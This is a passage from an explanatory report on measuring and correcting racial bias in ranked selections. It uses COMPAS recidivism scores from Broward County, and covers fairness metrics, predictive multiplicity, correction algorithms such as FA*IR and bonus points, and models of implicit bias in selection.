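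Yet among defendants who got the benefit, Black and white defendants were rearrested at about the same rate. If Black defendants had faced a stricter standard, those who got the benefit should have been rearrested less often than their white counterparts, but they were rearrested slightly more often. Northpointe could fairly say that a score of 1 indicates equally low risk for anyone who has it. ProPublica could also fairly say that, among defendants who were never rearrested, Black defendants had less than half the chance white defendants had of getting the benefit.

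The first claim holds only for rearrest. About 23% of Black defendants who scored 1 were rearrested, compared with 21% of white defendants with the same score. If Black reoffenders were 10% more likely to be arrested than white reoffenders, that would be enough to explain the difference.

### A burden for the highest scores

Now suppose the county has 277 places in an intensive supervision programme and gives them to everyone who scored 10, the highest score. In the regression sample, 227 of these 277 people are Black. That is 82%, compared with 60% of the pool and about 67% of the people who were rearrested.

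Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 81% of defendants who scored 10 were rearrested. If that rate holds for both groups, about 43 Black and 10 white defendants would get intensive supervision but not be rearrested. That is about 3% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and under 1% of the white ones. The figure for white defendants is very uncertain because only 50 of them scored 10.

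Far fewer people are wrongly burdened in this example than miss out on the benefit in the first, but the burden falls more unequally. If the 277 places were in a good drug treatment programme instead, white defendants who needed treatment would have the stronger complaint.

### Measuring the order from the top down

These examples each look at one cutoff. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed measures that summarise a whole list. They look at the first 10 people, then the first 20, the first 30 and so on, and compare the protected group's share of each of these prefixes with its share of everybody. Their simplest measure, the normalized discounted difference, is

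rND = (1/Z) × sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of (1/log₂ i) × |protected share of the first i − protected share of all|

The factor 1/log₂ i gives early prefixes more weight, on the principle that it is better to be near the top. Z is the largest value the sum could take for a list of that length and a group of that size. An rND of 0 therefore means that the group's share of every prefix matches its share of the whole list, and 1 means that the two groups are as separated as possible.

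A second measure, rKL, replaces the simple difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A third, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other people. Yang and Stoyanovich say that rRD is meaningful only when the protected group is a minority, so they could not use it for Black defendants, who are 51% of ProPublica's file.

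They ranked the defendants in the file by each COMPAS score and by the number of prior arrests:

| Ranked by | Race: rND | Race: rKL | Sex: rND | Sex: rRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Violent score | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Prior arrests | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Ranking defendants by COMPAS score separates Black defendants from the others about twice as much as ranking them by number of prior arrests does, as measured by rND. Age is a likely reason, since COMPAS gives younger people higher scores and the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger.

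Yang and Stoyanovich noticed that the ranking by prior arrests looks much less fair by rND than by rKL, but the two measures use different scales. If a group is 51% of the pool and 61% of a prefix, the KL divergence is about 0.02. If the group is 71% of the prefix, the difference in shares doubles and the divergence quadruples to about 0.08. Halving the difference, as the ranking by prior arrests roughly does, should therefore cut rKL to about a quarter, and it does. The ranking's rKL of 0.04 is therefore no more reassuring than its rND of 0.23.

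rND also discounts lower positions only mildly. The prefix of 10 people has a weight of 0.30, the prefix of 100 people 0.15 and the prefix of 1,000 people 0.10. A list of 7,000 people has 700 prefixes, and the 10 that end within the first 100 positions carry only about 3% of the total weight. An agency with 100 places would therefore learn little from an rND calculated over the whole list.

A bigger limitation is that neither measure uses rearrest. By the same formula, a list that put everyone who was rearrested ahead of everyone who was not would have an rND of roughly 0.13, because the base rates differ. The COMPAS figure of 0.44 is more than three times that, but this does not show that the scores are miscalibrated. A tool that scored all defendants at the base rate for their race would be perfectly calibrated, and its list would put every Black defendant ahead of every white one, with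 an rND close to 1. The less a score distinguishes between people within each group, the more the difference between the groups determines the order.

### Comparing people across groups

Northpointe's evidence on ranking is an AUC of 0.69 for each group, which measures only how well the scores rank defendants within that group. A single list also ranks Black and white defendants against each other. If every rearrested defendant is paired with every defendant who was not rearrested, almost half of the pairs have one Black and one white person, by ProPublica's counts.

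*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, as the probability that a randomly chosen rearrested person from one group has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person from the other group who was not rearrested. There are two xAUCs, depending on which group the rearrested person comes from. If every Black defendant's score rose by the same amount, the gap between the two xAUCs would widen, but the AUC within each group would not change.

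When a score has only two values, each of these figures is easy to calculate:

AUC = (1 + true positive rate of the first group − false positive rate of the second group) / 2

The first column below gives the results of applying this formula to COMPAS's labels, with 5 as the cutoff. The second gives the results of Kallus and Zhou, who trained their own logistic regression on the data to get finer-grained scores instead of using the COMPAS scores.

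| Who is compared | COMPAS labels | Kallus and Zhou's model |
|---|---|---|
| Black, rearrested, with Black, not rearrested | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| White, rearrested, with white, not rearrested | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Black, rearrested, with white, not rearrested | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| White, rearrested, with Black, not rearrested | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the COMPAS label is barely better than a coin toss at ranking a white defendant who was rearrested above a Black defendant who was not. The gap between the two cross-group figures is 0.21 in both columns. By the formula, the gap for the labels is the average of ProPublica's two gaps in error rates, 21.4 and 19.7 percentage points. The cross-group AUC therefore applies a version of ProPublica's test to ranked lists, and a calibrated score can fail it. Kallus and Zhou's own model was well calibrated within each group.

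They checked whether the type of model was responsible by repeating the analysis with an algorithm designed for ranking. The cross-group figures were 0.83 and 0.60, almost the same as before.

They also split the disparity by outcome. The model was better at ranking rearrested Black defendants above defendants of any race who were not rearrested (0.77, against 0.64 for rearrested white defendants). It was also better at ranking white defendants who were not rearrested below defendants of any race who were (0.78, against 0.70 for Black defendants who were not rearrested). The first gap is larger, so more of the disparity comes from white defendants who were rearrested but ranked as fairly safe than from Black defendants who were not rearrested but ranked as risky.

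*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* uses the actual deciles and averages the gap between the groups' error rates over every cutoff, weighting each cutoff by the number of defendants with that score. If every point on the scale counted equally instead, a developer could lower the average by stretching the parts of the scale where the gap was small, without changing anyone's rank.

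| Measure | Average gap, Black against white | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates among people not rearrested | 0.161 | below 0.01 |
| Error rates among people rearrested | 0.154 | below 0.01 |
| Calibration | 0.034 | 0.30 |
| ROC curves within each group | 0.016 | 0.31 |
| ROC curves across groups | 0.273 | below 0.01 |

The gap disadvantages Black defendants at every cutoff, so the first figure, 0.161, is also the difference in average position on the list. In a list of 1,000 people, Black defendants who were not rearrested would on average be about 160 places closer to the high-risk end than white defendants who were not rearrested.

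The gap across groups is 0.273, larger than the 0.21 from the model Kallus and Zhou used in place of the COMPAS scores, so their model did not exaggerate the problem. The calibration gap is small and mostly favours Black defendants, in line with the other tests of the deciles. An average over all cutoffs is useful for comparing tools, but an agency that already knows it has 277 places learns more from the racial make-up of the 277 people.

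### Equally accurate models, different orders

All these measures start from a given ranking. But a developer could usually have built an equally accurate model that ranked people differently, and the data would not show which ranking was right.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) give a simple example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. In it, 100 people fall into four types of 25 each, and no rule of a certain kind can be right about all four types. Four such rules are each wrong about a different type, so all four are 75% accurate, and accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. Yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, and for every person, one rule's prediction differs from the other three.

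They then looked for rival rules in the Broward data. The starting point was the most accurate rule that adds up points for age, sex, prior offences, juvenile record and type of charge, which was wrong about 32.7% of people. The search for rivals had two parts:

1. For each person, they found the most accurate rule that gave that person the opposite prediction. For 44% of people, there was one whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. They call this share the *ambiguity*.
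2. They found the single rule within the same margin that disagreed most with the original. It changed the prediction for 17% of people. They call this the *discrepancy*.

For one defendant whom the best rule predicted would be rearrested, a rule with the same error rate predicted the opposite.

The 44% is a worst case, because it includes anyone for whom even one rule among a vast number disagrees. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 rules with ordinary software, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy 7%. A developer who tried a few models in the usual way would probably see figures closer to these. Adding a fairness requirement still left many rules to choose from. When they searched the rivals for rules with the smallest gap in accuracy between Black defendants and others, they found 102 within 1% of the best.

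Marx and colleagues built simple rules to predict violent rearrest. They found that 72.9% of Black defendants could get a conflicting prediction from a rule whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. A developer's choice among rules that are nearly as accurate as each other therefore affects Black defendants more. These rules are not the COMPAS formula, so the percentages do not show how many COMPAS scores would change.

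The most recent evidence suggests less disagreement, though it comes from another country and another tool. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Its data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. It counts people as reoffending only if they committed a new crime and returned to prison for it within five years, which is a stricter outcome than rearrest.

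Researchers built 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. When they tested the rules on the 1,881 people released in 2019, two rules chosen at random gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. The remaining 30% or so got conflicting predictions, and most of them were close to the cutoff.

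Equally accurate rules could have agreed much less often. Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on how often models with a given error rate must agree. If each of the 78 rules were wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of Singh and Castillo's basic scoring rule, two of them might agree only 54% of the time. The observed 91% is much higher because the rules made mostly the same mistakes, even though they weighted the same facts quite differently. Every rule also had to ensure that a worse answer never lowered the risk, which ruled out some odd alternatives. The 91% is an average over pairs of rules that the search happened to find, whereas Marx and colleagues looked for the rule most likely to disagree.

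Both studies count changed labels, but two models can agree on who is above a cutoff and still rank those people differently. If there are too few places for everyone above the cutoff, the two models can select different people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) comes closer to this problem by applying the same two measures to estimates of risk. It counts a person as affected if a rival model changes their estimated risk by at least a chosen amount.

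Raw scores on Northpointe's general scale lie much closer together in deciles 5 to 9 than in decile 1, so a small change in someone's raw score usually moves them past more people in those higher deciles. The ranking is therefore least reliable where scores are crowded together, and changes in rank affect selection most for people near the last available place.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 rules assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this raised accuracy to 71.2%, from 64.6% with the basic scoring rule, and cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28%. It also raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%, so more people who went on to reoffend would have counted as low risk. They recommend the policy only for punitive decisions, because a low score would count against someone who needed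 a place in a treatment programme.

The policy works for labels because an official can give any number of people the benefit of the doubt. When a list has a fixed number of places, lowering one person's risk score moves someone else down, and the official still has to turn away everyone below the last place.

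## How can a ranking be corrected for biased scores?

An agency with a fixed number of places can correct a ranking without replacing the tool behind it by reordering the finished list, adjusting one group's scores, changing the weights in the scoring formula, or moving the boundaries between risk bands. Computer scientists have tried all of these on the Broward data. Nearly all of their methods aim to bring the share of Black defendants among the people selected close to their share of the pool. These methods take almost no account of rearrest, so a more representative list may or may not be a better one.

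### Representation at every point in the list

A rule can require representation in the selected group as a whole or at every point in the list. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), illustrates the difference with eight university applicants, half of them women, and four interview places. The top four by score are three men and one woman, with a total score of 47. Replacing the lowest-scoring of these men with the next woman gives two of each and a total of 45. But the first two interviews still go to men, so women lose out if the university stops early. Swapping the second and third people fixes this without changing who gets an interview.

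How far down a ranking someone reads can greatly change the mix of people they see. On the German job site XING, men made up 90% of the first 10 results and 73% of the first 40 in a search for economists.

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) turned the stricter requirement into an algorithm, FA\*IR. The user names a protected group and sets a minimum share, p, that the group should have throughout the list. The share might come from a law, such as Spain's rule that women must be at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts. The algorithm can't determine whether a gap in scores has a legitimate cause, so the user has to decide that beforehand.

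FA\*IR does not require the exact share at every position, because even a fair process would sometimes fall short. Imagine filling each position by tossing a coin that chooses the protected group with probability p. FA\*IR rejects a list only if the coin would rarely produce so few protected people. If x of the first i people are protected, those i positions pass when

F(x; i, p) > α

where F is the binomial probability of getting x or fewer protected people in i tosses, and α is the significance level. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a list can begin with three unprotected people, because the coin does that 12.5% of the time. It can't begin with four, because the chance is then 6.25%. Repeating the calculation for each position gives a table of minimum counts:

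| Positions filled | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 9–11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

There is no maximum, so a list with too many protected people always passes.

### Building the list

FA\*IR sorts the protected people into one queue by score and everyone else into another, then fills the list from the top:

1. If the list would otherwise fall below the minimum count for the next position, take the first person in the protected queue.
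2. If not, compare the people at the front of the two queues and take the one with the better score. A protected person wins a tie.

Suppose an agency has 12 places and higher scores are better. Scores in the protected queue begin 88, 81, 76, 70, and those in the other queue begin 97, 95, 93, 91, 89, 86, 84, 83, 79, 75. A colour-blind ranking orders people by score alone. P marks a protected person.

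| Position | Minimum | Colour-blind ranking | FA\*IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 4 | 1 | 91 | 88 (P) |
| 5 | 1 | 89 | 91 |
| 6 | 1 | 88 (P) | 89 |
| 7 | 2 | 86 | 81 (P) |
| 8 | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| 9 | 3 | 83 | 76 (P) |
| 10 | 3 | 81 (P) | 84 |
| 11 | 3 | 79 | 83 |
| 12 | 4 | 76 (P) | 70 (P) |

The minimum forces a choice at positions 4, 7, 9 and 12. The person with a 79 loses a place on the list to the person with a 70, and Zehlike and colleagues call this 9-point difference the loss in selection utility. They call the largest such difference among people who stay on the list the loss in ordering utility. Here it is 8 points, because the person with an 84 falls from eighth to tenth, below someone with a 76.

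Zehlike and colleagues proved that no list that meets the minimum counts and keeps each group in score order has smaller losses than FA\*IR's. Two such lists with the same number of protected people must contain the same people, so the selection loss depends only on that number. FA\*IR takes a lower-scoring protected person only when the table requires it, so it never displaces more people than necessary. The guarantee holds only if there are enough protected people to meet the minimum counts. Otherwise, the end of the list may fail the test.

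### Correcting for repeated tests

FA\*IR tests every position, so a fair list has many chances to fail. Of the lists of 12 that the coin produces, 14.6% miss a minimum in the table above, not 10%. The minimum increases at positions 4, 7, 9 and 12, where 6.2%, 3.1%, 3.5% and 1.7% of lists first miss it.

Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the significance level for each test until the overall chance of rejecting a fair list is 10%. A standard formula for independent tests would set the level at about 0.0001 for a list of 1,000. But tests of the first 500 people and the first 501 use almost the same data, so they mostly pass or fail together, and a level of 0.0096 is low enough. For a short list, there may be no level that gives exactly 10%. With 12 people, the overall chance jumps from 7.5% to 11.1% as the level rises.

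### Choosing 1,000 people for a pardon

Zehlike and colleagues used about 18,000 people from the Broward data to simulate choosing the 1,000 with the lowest risk, as if for a pardon or a reduced sentence. Black people were 51.2% of the pool but only 25% of those chosen when race was ignored. FA\*IR, with its minimum share set to 50%, raised their share to 46%.

They also tried a method by Feldman and colleagues, which I'll call quantile matching. It gives each protected person the score of the unprotected person with the same rank within their own group. The losses below are based on scores scaled from 0 to 1.

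| | Colour-blind | FA\*IR | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of the list | 25% | 46% | 51% |
| Selection utility loss | 0 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Ordering utility loss | 0 | 0.203 | 0.228 |
| Largest drop in rank | 0 | 319 | 393 |
| NDCG | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.978 |

The drop in rank is for the person with the largest ordering loss. NDCG adds up the scores on the list, with more weight on the top positions, and divides by the total for the colour-blind list. The correction barely lowers NDCG, but about 210 people lose a place under FA\*IR and about 260 under quantile matching. FA\*IR left out one person whose score was better than a selected person's by about a tenth of the whole scale.

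FA\*IR preserves more of the original order, partly because it selects fewer Black people. The comparison would be fairer if both methods had selected the same share of Black people.

All of these losses are calculated with the COMPAS scores as the measure of quality. Zehlike and colleagues consider the scores proven to be biased, which fits the unequal error rates but not the evidence on calibration for rearrest. If the scores do understate how safe Black defendants are, some of the measured loss is not real, and the correction may improve the selection.

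Women were 19% of the pool and 28% of the colour-blind list. FA\*IR with a minimum of 20% left their share at 28% because it was already above the minimum. Quantile matching cut it to 19% to match their share of the pool.

### Why a target of 50% gives 46%

The minimum in FA\*IR's table is lower than the target because it allows for chance. If the target is half of a list of 1,000, the number of protected people is treated like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of about 15.8. At the corrected significance level of 0.0096, a list fails only if it is more than about 2.3 standard deviations below the average, so 463 protected people are enough. The COMPAS scores favour other defendants, so FA\*IR adds Black defendants only when the table requires it, and the list ends up at the minimum.

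The allowance is larger near the top of a list. In the same list of 1,000, the first six people could all be unprotected, and the first 100 need only 38 protected people. The allowance is also larger for short lists. With 100 places and a target of 50%, the corrected level is 0.0207 and the list needs at least 40 protected people.

An agency that wants half of its 1,000 places to go to Black defendants should therefore set p to about 54%. It is easy to mistake p for the share of Black defendants on the final list, especially when there are few places.

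### What quantile matching assumes

Quantile matching selects people from each group in proportion to the group's share of the pool, whatever the cause of the difference in scores. In ProPublica's regression sample, 29% of white defendants scored 1. The 29% of Black defendants with the lowest scores include everyone with a 1 or a 2 and about two thirds of those with a 3. Quantile matching would treat them all as if they had scored 1. It would also change most of the 5s given to Black defendants to 3s.

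This makes sense if biased arrests account for the whole difference between the groups' scores. But Black and white defendants with the same decile score were rearrested at similar rates, so the method would put Black defendants level with white defendants who had a lower rearrest rate. Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial correction that mixes the original scores with the matched ones, but the agency then has to choose the mix. With FA\*IR, it can set a group's share of the top ranks directly.

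### Adding points

*Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (Gale and Marian, 2023) proposes giving everyone in a protected group the same number of bonus points. For COMPAS, where a low score is better, the agency ranking people subtracts the points instead. People can see how the correction changes their score, and the agency can publish the number of points before it ranks anybody.

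Their algorithm finds the points by trial and error:

1. Draw a random sample, such as 500 people, and rank them with the current points.
2. Compare the group's share of the selected people with its share of the sample.
3. If the group is underrepresented, add points in proportion to the gap. If it is overrepresented, remove some, but never go below zero, because people would see that as a penalty.
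4. Repeat with new samples and smaller steps, average the last results, and round to the nearest half point.

Gale and Marian applied this method to the decile scores of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's file, with race as the attribute to correct. It reduced the racial disparity considerably across different numbers of places. A version that aimed at equal false positive rates, and so did use rearrest data, also narrowed the gaps in those rates. Gale and Marian show their results as curves and don't give the number of points used.

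The scores were hard to work with because they have only ten values. The counts of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression sample show why. Suppose the county has 970 places for the lowest-risk defendants, 60% of the pool is Black, and a lottery breaks ties.

| Points taken off Black defendants' scores | Black share of the 970 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 73% |

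A half-point correction has no effect, because it only moves Black defendants who scored 1 ahead of white defendants who would get a place anyway. A one-point correction happens to be exactly right, and a 1.5-point correction overshoots by 13 percentage points.

The right number of points also depends on the number of places. If the county had 1,637 places, the same one-point adjustment would make only 53% of the selected people Black. Gale and Marian offer a version of the adjustment that works well on average across many different numbers of places, but for any particular number it works less well than points chosen for that number.

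Their strongest evidence is from New York City schools, where the scores are much finer-grained. They chose bonus points using one year's students and tested them on the next year's, selecting the top 5%. A combined measure of disparity fell from 0.37 to 0.03. English learners needed 11.5 points and low-income students only 1, probably because students could already get up to 12 points for the poverty level of their school. Officials in Paris chose bonus points without this kind of calculation, and one school ended up with 83% low-income students when the goal was 40%.

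### Changing the weights

A developer can instead look for a formula that produces a representative list without treating anyone differently by group. *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for scores that are weighted sums of several attributes. The user proposes weights, and the system either accepts them or suggests the closest weights that meet the user's requirement.

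Infinitely many possible weights produce only a limited number of orders. Suppose one person has 1 and 2 on two attributes, and another has 2 and 1. The second person ranks higher when the first attribute has more weight, and the first person ranks higher when the second attribute does, so their order changes only where the weights are equal. The system finds the weights at which each pair of people switches order, then checks one set of weights in each region between those points.

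One test used 6,889 people from the Broward data, about half of them Black, and required that at most 60% of the top-ranked 30% be Black. Of 100 random sets of weights, 52 already met this requirement. The system found acceptable weights for the other 48, all within an angle of 0.6 radians of the original weights and 38 of them within 0.4. Such changes can be large. With two equally weighted attributes, a shift of 0.4 radians changes the split from 50–50 to about 71–29, and a shift of 0.6 changes it to about 84–16.

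*Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2025) limits how far each weight in the scoring function can move. Its test used six attributes from ProPublica's file, with weights adding up to 1, to select 50 people, and required 40% to 60% of them to be Black. Of 50 random sets of weights, 44 failed to meet this requirement.

| Largest change allowed in any weight | Failing sets repaired |
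|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3 of 44 |
| 0.05 | 8 of 44 |
| 0.075 | 18 of 44 |

Even when weights could change by almost half of the average weight, most of the failing formulas could not be made acceptable. Cai points out that such a failure is useful because the designer learns that the original idea of what should count is incompatible with the representation they want. When a repair did exist, the selected people's total score, measured by the original formula, fell by only about 0.4% with a limit of 0.05 and 2.4% with a limit of 0.075.

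Both studies ranked people by items in the file, such as the number of juvenile offences and the number of days between the charge and the assessment, rather than by their COMPAS scores. Some of these items make little sense as measures of risk. Cai's attributes include the end of the follow-up period, which nobody could know when the county assessed the defendant. The results are therefore good tests of the algorithms but give little indication of how far Northpointe would have to change its formula. Only Northpointe could try such a change, because it keeps the formula's weights secret.

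Cai prefers new weights partly for legal reasons. Changing a list after scoring can mean applying different standards to different groups, which he thinks might invite a challenge like *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam. New weights apply equally to everyone, but the designer still chooses them by looking at the racial make-up of the resulting list, so it is unclear how much legal protection they would give.

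### Redrawing the risk bands

Some agencies see only a score band, such as Low, Medium or High. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) looks for band boundaries that give every band the same mix of groups as the whole pool, while keeping the bands as close to equal in size as possible.

In one example, 16 people are listed in order of income, half of them blue and half red. Four bands of four would be biased, because the lowest would have three red people and one blue. To find better boundaries, the algorithm goes up the list and notes each position where exactly half the people so far are blue. These are positions 6, 8, 12 and 14. Every valid boundary must be at one of them, because if each band is half blue, half the people so far must be blue wherever a band ends. Boundaries after positions 6, 8 and 12 produce four bands of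 6, 2, 4 and 4 people.

Exact solutions often don't exist. In tests on German credit data, there was no exact solution in about a third of cases with three bands and nearly 60% of cases with five. When the researchers allowed each band's mix to differ from the pool's by up to three percentage points, they always found a solution, usually with bands of almost equal size.

They also tested COMPAS raw scores with four racial groups and report results consistent with those for the credit data. The problem looks much harder in ProPublica's counts for the general score. Among the Black and white defendants in the regression sample, 60% are Black. If we split the deciles into two bands, the upper band has its lowest Black share when it covers deciles 2 to 10, and that share is still 65%. Adding more bands narrows the top band and raises its Black share. Therefore, no set of boundaries between the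 deciles can keep every band within three points, or even five, of the overall share.

Moving a boundary doesn't change the order in which people are ranked. It can even out small differences between groups if they change direction along the scale, but not when one group becomes steadily more common as scores rise, as Black defendants do in Broward County. In the researchers' simulations, when the groups' averages were one standard deviation apart, only one of 30 datasets had an exact solution.

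### What the user has to know

The methods need different information, and some need to know a person's race at the moment of selection.

| Method | What the user must supply | Uses each person's race when selecting? |
|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR | A minimum share, and a judgement that the gap in scores is unjustified | Yes |
| Quantile matching | The full distribution of scores in both groups | Yes |
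| Compensating points | Representative past data and, ideally, the number of places | Yes |
| New weights | The attributes behind the scores, the acceptable shares, and how far the weights may move | No, only when choosing the weights |
| New bands | Raw scores, the groups' shares of the pool, and a tolerance | No, only when drawing the bands |

An agency that buys COMPAS could use FA\*IR, quantile matching or points without help from Northpointe, because these methods work on the finished scores. It could also redraw the bands if it has the raw scores, but it could not change the weights.

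### Several protected groups at once

The 2017 version of FA\*IR handles only one protected group, so a list with enough Black people could still have too few women, or almost no Black women. A 2022 extension handles several groups, but they can't overlap, so Black women have to form a separate group. The number of groups grows quickly with each added characteristic.

Points are simpler, because people in two groups receive both sets. Gale and Marian compared the two methods on 2,500 New York students, the most they could run the FA\*IR extension on. The extension reduced the original ranking's combined disparity from 0.32 to 0.105, and points reduced it to 0.007. The test favoured points, since the extension could correct for only the three most disadvantaged subgroups and aims only for a statistical minimum rather than exact representation.

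The 2017 system for choosing weights can also enforce several limits at once. In one test on the Broward data, Asudeh and colleagues allowed at most 90 men, 60 Black people and 52 people aged 30 or under in the top 100. Acceptable weights were never more than 0.28 radians from the original ones, but there were only two attributes to weigh.

Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, extended his method to overlapping groups and looked for the acceptable weights closest to the original ones. He set separate ranges for Black people, men and Black men among the 50 people selected, and 45 of 50 random sets of weights failed to meet them. He could repair 7 of the 45 when each weight could change by at most 0.05, and 16 when the limit was 0.075. He repaired only slightly fewer than with race alone, perhaps because the additional ranges were wide. Men, for example, could make up 70% to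 90% of the selection.

Ties make the problem harder. If the county has 300 places, any 300 of the 970 Black and white defendants who scored 1 in the regression sample are a correct top 300, so the county could choose 180 Black and 120 white defendants to match the pool's racial makeup without changing any scores. With one protected group, the smallest and largest number of its members that the ties allow are easy to calculate. With many overlapping groups, each choice changes several counts at once, and Cai proved that even checking whether one formula can satisfy all the limits is NP-hard.

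The check remains practical with a few groups because Cai's algorithm doesn't consider every person separately. It counts how many of the tied people have each combination of characteristics, then searches over how many to take from each. Race and sex give only four combinations in the Broward data: Black men, Black women, other men and other women.

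## When does correcting a ranking improve the selection?

Correcting a ranking improves the selection if the gap in scores between groups is mostly a mistake, and makes it worse if the gap reflects a real difference in what the agency is selecting for. Researchers distinguish a person's latent score, their true quality for the purpose at hand, from their observed score, the possibly biased measurement the agency sees. The agency wants the people with the best latent scores but can sort only by observed scores. In the models below, a higher score is better.

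### A reserved place

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, modelled a hiring committee picking finalists from a large pool to find out when the Rooney rule raises the quality of the finalists. The National Football League adopted this rule in 2002, and it requires a team hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate.

Their model works as follows:

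- There are n majority applicants and αn minority applicants, with α at most 1.
- Everyone's latent score comes from the same distribution, in which the chance of a score of at least t is t^−(1+δ). When δ is small, a few people are far ahead of everyone else, as with scientists' citation counts.
- The committee sees majority applicants' scores correctly but divides every minority applicant's score by β, which is greater than 1.
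- It picks the k applicants with the highest observed scores.

If all k finalists are majority applicants, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked one with the highest-ranked minority applicant. This improves the selection on average only if the minority applicant has the higher expected latent score of the two, given that the committee ranked that applicant lower.

The simplest case has two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every minority applicant below every majority applicant. Let z be the expected score of the best majority applicant, who is a finalist with or without the rule.

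1. The second-best majority applicant has an expected score of δ/(1+δ) × z.
2. The best minority applicant has an expected score of α^(1/(1+δ)) × z.
3. The reserved place therefore helps if α^(1/(1+δ)) is greater than δ/(1+δ).

If δ is 1, the second-best majority applicant is worth half as much as the best majority applicant, and the best minority applicant is worth √α times as much as the best majority applicant. The rule then helps if there is more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants.

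With a finite bias, the rule helps two finalists on average if φ is greater than 1, where

φ = α^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−d) × (1 + d/(1 + c))] / [d × (1 + c)^(−1−d)]

with d = δ/(1+δ) and c = α × β^−(1+δ). For δ = 1, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | The reserved place helps if β is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 9 |
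| 25 or fewer | never |

When the bias is mild, the committee's order is mostly right, so the rule usually replaces a stronger finalist with a weaker one. With equal groups and β at 1.85, about 58% of swaps bring in a better person, but the average gain is zero because a bad swap loses more on average than a good one gains.

A power law suits citations better than the risk of rearrest, which cannot exceed 100%. Kleinberg and Raghavan also considered scores with an upper limit. With two places and groups of equal size, they found that reserving one place raises expected quality for essentially any bias if the pool is large enough.

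The Rooney Rule may also reduce the selection panel's own bias. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) models a panel whose bias shrinks as it sees the people it has chosen. The bias shrinks faster with the rule, at a rate of roughly one over the length of the shortlist, compared with one over the number of candidates without it. This benefit depends on selectors who learn, so it would not apply to a fixed formula like the one in COMPAS.

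### Equal shares of the places

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extended the model to ranked lists, with a minimum number of people from the affected group at or above each position. Its results for evenly spread scores are easy to check by hand.

Suppose that groups A and B each have n people, that latent scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that there are n places. The selector sees group A's scores correctly but sees each group B score as half its actual value, so group B's observed scores run from 0 to 0.5.

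1. At an observed cutoff of 1/3, two thirds of group A and one third of group B get a place, which fills the n places exactly.
2. The chosen members of group A have latent scores from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 2/3. They contribute 2/3 × 2/3 × n = 0.444n.
3. The chosen members of group B have latent scores from 2/3 to 1, with an average of 5/6. They contribute 1/3 × 5/6 × n = 0.278n.
4. The total latent quality is 0.722n.

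If each group gets half the places instead, the selector takes everyone with a latent score above 0.5. Their average is 0.75, so the total is 0.75n, the highest possible. Equal shares work because halving every score in group B doesn't change the order within the group. The selector doesn't need to know the size of the bias, since the same rule would work if group B's scores were cut by 10% or 90%.

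As the bias becomes extreme, group A takes every place and the total falls to 0.5n, two thirds of the best possible. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found the same limit for a system that assigns people to several institutions. A single quota across all the institutions was not enough, because disadvantaged candidates got places but less often at their first choice. A county with one good treatment programme and one poor one would need a minimum number of places for the disadvantaged group in each.

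### The same scores with a real difference

Now suppose that group B's observed scores are accurate, so its latent scores do run from 0 to 0.5. The selector sees the same numbers as before, but ranking by score now gives the best possible total, 0.583n, and equal shares lower it to 0.563n. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that if scores measure potential correctly, admitting more people from the lower-scoring group must lower the average.

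A selector therefore cannot tell from the observed scores alone whether equal shares help. The total observed score falls by 3.6% in both cases, but in the biased case the true total rises by 3.8%.

In practice, a gap between groups' scores may be partly real. The table also includes a case in which group B's latent scores run from 0 to 0.75, so half of the apparent difference between the groups' top scores is a mistake. Totals are given as multiples of n.

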